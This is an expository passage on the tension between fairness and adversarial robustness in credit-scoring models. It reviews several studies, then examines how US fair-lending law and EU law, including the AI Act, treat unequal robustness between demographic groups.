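*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* examines attacks that aim to make a model unfair by raising the scores of the advantaged group, which has the higher approval rate, and lowering those of the disadvantaged group. Both these attacks and ordinary accuracy attacks lower the scores of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group and raise the scores of bad borrowers in the advantaged group. Training that makes decisions about these borrowers resistant to one attack also makes those decisions resistant to the other.

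For everyone else, the two attacks push in opposite directions, and the argument needs a theorem. *To be Robust and to be Fair*, a 2023 preprint in which Chai and Wang make essentially the same case, gives the details. Take a good borrower in the advantaged group whom the model approves, and the most similar such borrower in the disadvantaged group. Then

change in A's score under an accuracy attack ≤ change in B's score under a fairness attack + √n × α × K × Σ d,

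where n is the number of features, α is the size of each step of the attack, K limits how quickly the model's gradient can change from one application to another, and d is the distance between the two borrowers, which the formula adds up over the steps.

Suppose there are 25 features, the attack takes ten steps of 0.01, K is 0.5, and the two borrowers stay 0.2 apart. The last term is 5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05. If the fairness attack can move B's predicted probability by at most 0.03, the accuracy attack can move A's by at most 0.08. If the nearest comparable borrower is 2 away instead of 0.2, the last term is 0.5 and the guarantee is almost useless. The theorem therefore helps most when the two groups have similar credit files.

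A second theorem works in the other direction. For good borrowers whom the model wrongly refuses, it bounds how differently a fairness attack can affect the two groups. This bound tightens as the model gets better at resisting accuracy attacks.

Both theorems require the gradient to change smoothly, so they don't cover tree ensembles or conventional scorecards, whose scores jump. The proofs also treat the model as linear within each step and ignore the remainder. Both results are upper limits, so a tighter limit doesn't prove that the actual change gets smaller.

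### What happened on German Credit

Chai and Wang tested neural networks on three tabular datasets (Adult income records, COMPAS criminal records and German Credit) and on celebrity photographs. They combined adversarial training with three ways of enforcing fairness: changing the training labels, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting the decisions afterwards. In their graphs, parity differences rose much more steeply under attack in ordinary models than in adversarially trained ones. A fairness constraint without adversarial training gave little protection.

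The preprint gives results by sex for German Credit. The figures below are for the version that changes the training labels. The reported accuracies make sense only if a "positive" prediction means high risk, so a negative prediction counts here as an approval.

| Size of the fairness attack | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks approved, women | 83% | 81% | 74% | 56% | 30% |
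| Good risks approved, men | 86% | 87% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Bad risks approved, women | 62% | 58% | 49% | 32% | 13% |
| Bad risks approved, men | 64% | 65% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

The model, which its designers trained to be both fair and robust, treats women and men almost alike on the original files. But an attack of size 0.2 takes approval away from about a third of the creditworthy women it had approved. The table doesn't show whether women's or men's approvals are more fragile, because the attack pushed women only toward refusal and men only toward approval. The figures are also approximate, and at several attack sizes the preprint's reported parity difference is smaller than these rates allow.

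The protection was weak because training could use only tiny perturbations. Chai and Wang chose the largest size at which training converged, which was 0.01 on German Credit, 0.005 on COMPAS and 0.2 on Adult. An attack of size 0.1 on COMPAS raised the parity difference between Black and white defendants from 7 to 40 points, while an attack of size 0.2 on Adult raised the parity difference only from 5 to 7 points.

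Even the Adult result is less reassuring than it looks. Before the attack, the model correctly identified 26.8% of high earners in each racial group. After the attack of 0.2, it identified 22.7% of the white high earners and 13.4% of the Black ones. The parity difference hardly changed because the model predicts a high income for so few people. The attack was meant to raise predictions for white people, but fewer of them received a favourable one, so it evidently didn't work as intended on this model. A stronger attack might have produced a wider gap.

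### Whether the two results conflict

Tran and colleagues add a fairness constraint to training on the original data and measure how often an attack causes errors, while Chai and Wang train on perturbed data and measure how unequal the predictions become under attack. Both findings can be true of the same model. Adding a fairness constraint might make it easier to attack, and then adding adversarial training might make its accuracy and fairness more stable. Fairness constraints on their own performed poorly in the preprint's experiments, which is, if anything, consistent with Tran and colleagues' warning.

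The findings would conflict only if there were evidence that a fairness constraint on the original data makes a model more robust. The theorem about fairness and accuracy attacks isn't evidence of this, because it assumes the model is trained against fairness attacks rather than constrained on the original data. Neither set of findings includes a measurement of the robustness gap between demographic groups.

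In *Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether fairness and robustness conflict during training. They gave a neural network two penalties, one for unequal rates of favourable predictions and one for errors under attack. Each penalty's gradient determines how training would adjust the model's weights to reduce that penalty. If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, a step that reduces one penalty increases the other, while at less than 90 degrees the same step reduces both.

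On Adult and COMPAS, the angle rose above 90 degrees within the first 20 passes through the data, then mostly settled close to 90. So the goals competed at first and later had little effect on each other. The early conflict was stronger where other features revealed the protected attribute. The angle reached about 110 degrees in Adult, where family relationship (such as husband or wife) is strongly associated with sex. These results do not support a general claim that the goals conflict or that they help each other.

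When Sun and colleagues corrected the data for fairness and then applied adversarial training, much of the original parity gap came back. Reversing the order didn't help either. They trace the gap's return to the perturbed records, whose labels could have a correlation of up to 0.85 with the protected attribute, so adding them to the training data brought back the bias that the correction had removed. A lender that makes its model fair and later hardens it against fraud should therefore measure fairness again.

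### A parity budget on income data

Rivas and Frank combined both goals on the Adult data by training on perturbed records while limiting the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The limits ranged from 7.1 to 15.8 percentage points, and the last column below uses 12.2. All figures are for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, so guessing gives 50%.

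| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with a parity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, original records | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Demographic parity difference, original records | 18.95 points | 18.48 points | 9.13 points |
| Demographic parity difference, under attack | 23.85 points | 19.18 points | 9.17 points |
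| Equal opportunity difference, original records | 12.2 points | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |
| Correct predictions that the attack reversed | 14.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

With adversarial training, attacks raised the parity difference by 0.7 points instead of 4.9. The training barely reduced the initial 19-point gap, however, and the equal opportunity difference grew.

The parity limit cut the gap by about half. Under attack, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points compared with adversarial training alone, but the model still did better than the ordinary one. On the original records, the full procedure lowered balanced accuracy by 7.3 points compared with ordinary training, a loss that matters more to a lender that receives few manipulated files.

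The last row is the most direct evidence on whether fairness makes a model easier to move. Adding the parity limit didn't increase the share of correct predictions that the attack reversed. For a small neural network, the share was 3.0% with the limit and 3.3% without it. This is evidence, though not decisive, against a general rule that parity weakens a model. Rivas and Frank didn't test a parity limit without adversarial training, the case Tran and colleagues warn about. They also don't report the reversals by sex, so the effect on the robustness gap is unknown.

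#### Why the advantage changed sides

Before the limit, the model recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women. Afterwards, it recognised the women more often. Let e be the original difference, men minus women, and let Δ_m and Δ_w be the changes in the two rates. The new difference is

e + Δ_m − Δ_w,

which is negative exactly when Δ_w − Δ_m > e. The rate for men fell by 15.75 points and the rate for women rose by 4.54. The relative shift was therefore 20.3 points, more than the original 17.3, and the new difference was −3.0.

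This condition is just bookkeeping and doesn't explain why a parity limit should cause such a shift. The explanation lies in how approval rates are built up. Write π for the share of a group who would repay, T for the approval rate among them, and F for the approval rate among those who would default. A group's approval rate is πT + (1 − π)F. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's and rearranging gives

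approval gap = π_A(T_A − T_B) + (1 − π_A)(F_A − F_B) + (π_A − π_B)(T_B − F_B).

In the first section's invented table, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and the model approved half of each group. The three terms were

0.6 × (80 − 86) + 0.4 × (5 − 14) + 0.1 × (86 − 14) = −3.6 − 3.6 + 7.2 = 0.

The last term is positive whenever group A has a larger share of good borrowers and the model can tell good from bad in group B. For the total to be zero, another term must be negative, which means that group A's good borrowers, its bad borrowers, or both are approved less often than their counterparts in group B. In the Adult data, men are much more likely than women to earn over $50,000, so a tight enough parity limit tends to put high-earning men at a disadvantage.

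At the strictest limit, the logistic model's parity difference under attack was only 0.25 points, but its equal opportunity difference was −19.9 points and its balanced accuracy was 59%. The limit at which the advantage switched from one group to the other varied between runs, and in 6 of the 24 series of runs the advantage never switched. A lender therefore can't look up a safe limit and has to check both differences on its own data.

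Most of the improvement in parity came from giving men fewer favourable predictions. With the 12.2-point limit, the rate of favourable predictions fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by less than 1 point for women. A lender that did the same with loans would mainly refuse more men and would help very few women.

### Methods that aim at the gap directly

Other researchers have designed training methods that combine fairness with some kind of robustness. The methods equalise different things, only one of which is the effect of an attack on each group.

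| Method | What it equalises | Reported cost | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaiR-N | Average distance to the boundary among people with unfavourable predictions | 1.3 points of accuracy | Income |
| Joint penalties (Sun and colleagues) | Rates of favourable predictions, while limiting errors under attack | At most 4.2% of accuracy | Income |
| Robust fair risk minimisation | The effect of attacks on each group | Not measured | None |
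| Distributionally robust scoring | Average predicted risk among defaulters in each age group | Little accuracy, but a great deal of computing | Credit |

FaiR-N comes close to addressing the robustness gap because it works with applicants' distances to the decision boundary, but groups with equal average distances can still have unequal flip rates. It also increases these distances overall, which makes approval harder to reach for refused applicants.

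Sun and colleagues also have a version for someone who controls the data but not the model. It reverses some training labels to improve fairness and adds perturbed records to improve robustness. On Adult, it changed 1,995 labels (6.3% of the records), added 4,940 perturbed records and reduced accuracy by up to 7.5%. In lending, reversing labels would mean recording some defaulters as having repaid and some borrowers who repaid as having defaulted, which a lender might find hard to justify to a supervisor.

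In the University of Genoa doctoral thesis *No Metric Is an Island*, Buselli (2025) targets the robustness gap itself, using robust fair risk minimisation. This method assumes an attacker who knows the model completely and can move each record by up to a fixed straight-line distance. It looks for a model that makes few errors while limiting how much more effective such attacks are against a disadvantaged group. Buselli studies whether the method is statistically consistent, meaning that the chosen model gets closer to the best permissible one as the data grow, and derives versions for linear models, kernel methods and neural networks. The thesis leaves experiments on real data for later work, so how much accuracy a lender would lose is still unknown.

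#### Robustness to a different population

Distributionally robust scoring is the only one of the four with results on several credit datasets. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*, Casas, Mues and Yu (2024) train a logistic regression against the worst population within a set distance of the training data. They do this to keep it accurate and fair if future applicants differ from past ones, for example after a recession. The distance is an average over all applicants, so a distance of 0.1 allows every application to move by 0.1, or one in ten to move by 1 while the rest stay fixed. A perturbation budget, by contrast, applies to each application separately. They state that credit scoring doesn't generally need to withstand unusual single applications, so they don't try to solve the problem of unequal margins.

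They compared younger and older applicants in five datasets, including German Credit and Taiwan Credit. AUC was lower than with ordinary logistic regression in three datasets, by at most 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and higher in the other two. Their main fairness measure is the difference between the age groups' average log predicted risk among people who defaulted. This difference fell from 0.219 to 0.088 on German Credit and to almost zero on the other four datasets.

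Much of that fall may be an artifact of the measure. The method shrinks the model's weights, which pulls everyone's predicted risk toward the same value, and Casas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure makes such models look better than they are. Suppose a model gives defaulters in one group a 40% risk and those in the other group a 20% risk. The difference between the logarithms of these risks is 0.69. If shrinkage changes the predictions to 31% and 29%, the difference drops to 0.07, but a lender with a cut-off of 30% still refuses the same people. Their margins don't change either, because a margin doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. On a second measure, which compares decisions at a cut-off, no method was clearly best.

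Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of applicants, so the researchers used only a sample of every dataset except German Credit. They consider the method currently impractical for lenders.

#### Keeping approvals through a model update

Another part of Buselli's thesis deals with a disturbance that every lender causes by replacing an old model with a new one. The new model can be more accurate on average and still get some people wrong whom the old model got right. Buselli calls it unfair regression when this happens more often in one group, and reduces it by penalizing such errors during training and considering them when choosing the model's settings.

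On German Credit, retraining a linear model with 750 applicants instead of 150 raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. The rate of newly wrong decisions differed by 12 percentage points between foreign and other applicants. With both corrections, the difference was 8 points and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 73%. The evidence is limited, however, because only 37 of the 1,000 people in German Credit belong to the smaller of these two groups, or about nine in a test set of 250. With so few people, chance alone could produce gaps of this size.

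## What lending law says about unequal robustness

Neither US lending law nor the European Union's AI Act mentions robustness gaps. A rule against discriminatory effects could apply to a robustness gap even when approval rates and accuracy are equal across groups. The main US regulation on fair lending contained such a rule until July 2026, and EU law still does.

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Group B is a racial minority, and some of the records contain errors.

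| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals if every record were correct | 500 | 500 |
| Approvals lost through errors | 20 | 40 |
| Refusals that errors turn into approvals | 20 | 40 |
| Approvals on the actual records | 500 | 500 |
| Downward flip rate | 4% | 8% |

Each group's approval rate is 50% with or without the errors. Accuracy also hardly changes if the people who lose loans and those who gain them are all near the cut-off and about equally likely to repay. But 40 people in group B lose loans because of the errors, compared with 20 in group A.

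### Treatment and effect in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it feeds race into its model or deliberately uses something neutral, such as a postcode, as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended.

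From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test" and took from employment cases such as *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it served a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably serve that need as well.

The lender in the example treats everyone alike, so an applicant could challenge it only under the effects test. The applicant would have to identify a practice, such as refusing people based on unchecked records, and show that it harms group B more. The lender would answer that it approves half of each group.

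The Supreme Court rejected a similar answer in the employment case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A written test eliminated Black candidates for promotion at a higher rate than white candidates, and the employer then promoted enough of the remaining Black candidates to remove the overall disparity. The Court held that the final numbers were no defence, because the law protected each individual's chance to compete. By the same reasoning, the 40 mistaken approvals in group B would not excuse the 40 mistaken refusals. But *Teal* relied on wording in the employment statute that ECOA lacks, so the argument was never certain to succeed in a lending case.

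A court would also have to decide whether to compare the rates at which the groups lose rightful approvals or the rates at which they keep them, and the choice would matter. Group B's flip rate is twice group A's, 8% compared with 4%, and the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But group B keeps 92% of its rightful approvals and group A keeps 96%, a ratio of 0.96. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio of success rates below 0.8 as a warning sign, and by that rule of thumb the gap is negligible.

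The applicant's best argument might be that the lender could easily make fewer wrong decisions. Suppose 600 applications, on both sides of the cut-off, are close enough for an ordinary error to change the decision, and checking each one costs $25. For $15,000, the lender could correct up to 120 wrong decisions, at as little as $125 each, without changing its model. It would have to check every application near the cut-off, because checking only group B's would itself be disparate treatment.

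### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that ECOA does not provide for that test. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

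The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, so that it now covers only statements that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. For-profit lenders may still run special credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit, but they can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. A bank therefore can't respond to a robustness gap with a programme that only minority applicants may join.

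The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB found no such phrase in ECOA. It acknowledged a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices, but gave the report less weight than the statute's text.

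Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics argued that ECOA's punitive damages provision, which has courts consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB replied that the provision could refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate purpose. Earlier court decisions don't settle whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims with little discussion, and two had assumed without deciding that they exist.

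The CFPB also worried that lenders who fear liability for unequal effects will make decisions by race to avoid those effects. This objection applies more strongly to a lender that adjusts its cut-off until approval rates match across groups than to one that corrects wrong records. A lender can recheck every file near the cut-off without knowing anyone's race, even if group B gains more from it.

To find the gap, however, the lender has to know or estimate each applicant's group. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use statistical estimates of race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined because the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders can still use these estimates to test for a robustness gap, but without the CFPB's confirmation.

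Regulation B does not require such a test either. A scoring system that uses age must meet statistical standards, and the lender must revalidate it often enough to keep it predictive. Revalidation methods in the official commentary include comparing default rates across score ranges and checking whether recent applicants still resemble earlier ones. The lender in the example could pass both checks, because neither involves altering a file or comparing racial groups.

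### Agencies, courts and states

The rule is part of a wider federal withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 an executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact that July. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

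Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first, in Washington, DC. The Alliance's co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and a ruling before then is unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

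The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. It challenges all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center. The Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs.

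Some states are strengthening fair-lending enforcement as the federal government retreats from it. Place (2026) reported on 3 September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. The governor can veto the bill. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

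### The American answer

Under the current Regulation B, the lender in the example has probably not broken the law. It didn't design its records to contain errors, and it gains nothing from refusing good borrowers in group B. Doing nothing after an audit reveals the gap still isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate. In a constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that such intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The conclusion would change if the lender kept an unreliable data source because its errors fell on minority applicants.

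A refused applicant could sue under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading, since courts decide for themselves what a statute means. But ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A victory in Washington or Massachusetts would therefore probably not make this lender liable for refusals it issued before then.

If the loans are mortgages, the Fair Housing Act also applies. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, and the CFPB's rule can't change that. The Court also warned that a statistical disparity is not enough, so a plaintiff must show that a particular lender policy caused it, which might be difficult. If group B's approvals are more fragile only because its scores are closer to the cut-off, the lender can argue that it applies the same policy of using recorded data to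 everyone and that the difference comes from the applicants' finances. If group B's files contain more errors, the lender can blame the credit bureau. The plaintiff's case is strongest where another model or an inexpensive check would have protected group B without increasing defaults.

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, deals with the errors themselves. It requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. An applicant of any race who is refused because of a report can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. This could restore many of the 60 lost loans, but each applicant has to notice the mistake, and the loan she wanted may be gone by the time the bureau corrects it. A dispute with the bureau won't fix a figure that the lender's own clerk mistyped.

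### Separate duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Some conventional logistic regression scorecards may not count as AI systems under the Act, but boosted tree ensembles and neural networks almost certainly do. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the user.

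Article 10 requires a provider to examine its training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the provider cannot detect and correct bias any other way, it may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for that purpose under strict safeguards.

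Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which covers both accidental perturbations and attacks. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. It must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, and the Act names inputs designed to cause a mistake as one example.

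The lender in the example could satisfy both duties without discovering that its model is less robust for one group. Its bias check would show equal approval rates. Its robustness test, which introduces typical errors into the whole set of applications, would show that 60 of 1,000 approvals flip, and the lender might reasonably call that 6% rate acceptable. The 6% is an average of 4% for one group and 8% for the other, but neither duty expressly requires the lender to calculate the rates separately.

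Other provisions come closer to addressing unequal robustness. The provider's technical documentation must report accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The instructions for users must state the robustness the provider tested and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. One could read "performance" to include robustness, but the Act doesn't state this, and the documentation rule mentions only accuracy. Before first using a credit scoring system, lenders must also assess which groups it is likely to affect and what harm it could do them. A careful lender would include wrongful refusals caused by data errors, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test for them.

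These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. The standards could still require providers to report robustness by group.

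### The European answer

The more immediate problem for a lender in the EU is an older law, the Race Equality Directive (2000), which forbids indirect discrimination in services available to the public. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Intent is irrelevant, as it was under the American effects test.

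An applicant from group B could argue that relying on unchecked records puts her group at such a disadvantage, because her group loses twice as many rightful approvals. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. Saving money on checks may be a legitimate aim, but a lender that could correct a wrong decision for $125 would struggle to show that checking nothing was necessary. Her claim is therefore stronger than it would be under Regulation B, though no established case law applies the directive to flip rates.

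A refused applicant would struggle to find evidence, because she knows about her own refusal but not how often errors reverse approvals in either group. European lenders rarely record ethnicity, so her lender may not know either. The AI Act's documentation could eventually give regulators some of this evidence, but without robustness figures by group it would lack the numbers she needs most.

In the EU, as in the United States, an applicant can act on an error without proving discrimination. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to see the data the lender holds about her and to have mistakes corrected. A directive whose rules apply from 20 November 2026 also lets applicants for most consumer loans ask for a human review if the lender assessed their creditworthiness automatically.

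### What to tell a refused applicant

All these individual remedies depend on the applicant learning why the lender refused her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an applicant is entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't pay.

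The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

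An explanation of that kind shows an applicant how far she is from the decision boundary. In the first section's example, a refused applicant needed $17,000 more recorded income for approval. If the lender tells her so, she might report a second job she forgot to mention or wait until she earns more, but an applicant willing to lie would also learn how much false income to add.

Several such letters together can also reveal the model's decision boundary. In that two-feature model, the first applicant learns that an income 0.225 standard deviations above average, with her debt still at 0.3, would put her exactly on the boundary. A second applicant, with average income and a debt of 0.4, learns that an income of 0.3 would do the same for him. Two points fix a straight line, so a broker who sees both letters knows the boundary for every applicant. A linear model with 30 features would take about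 30 suitable letters, which a busy broker could collect quickly. If applicants act on this knowledge, the lender may respond by raising its cut-off, which would harm honest applicants.

American law requires less disclosure. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short, or by how many months. Such a notice reveals much less about the model's decision boundary and is less useful to an applicant who wants to qualify next time.

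The conflict is milder when an error caused the refusal. If a lender recorded an applicant's $64,900 income as $60,000, she can spot the mistake by seeing the recorded figure, without knowing the cut-off or the weights. A lender could therefore print the main recorded values in every refusal letter, which would help honest applicants find mistakes and reveal almost nothing about the boundary to dishonest ones. In the example, this would help group B most, since it has twice as many approvals to recover, and the lender would not have to know who belongs to it.

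When an applicant's records are correct, the lender can be most open about the features it verifies. Advice to reduce a card balance by $2,000 does little to help an applicant lie, because the lender gets the balance from a credit bureau. It is riskier to tell her to raise her income if the lender doesn't check it. But if lenders give precise advice only about what they can verify, people with informal earnings will get the vaguest explanations.
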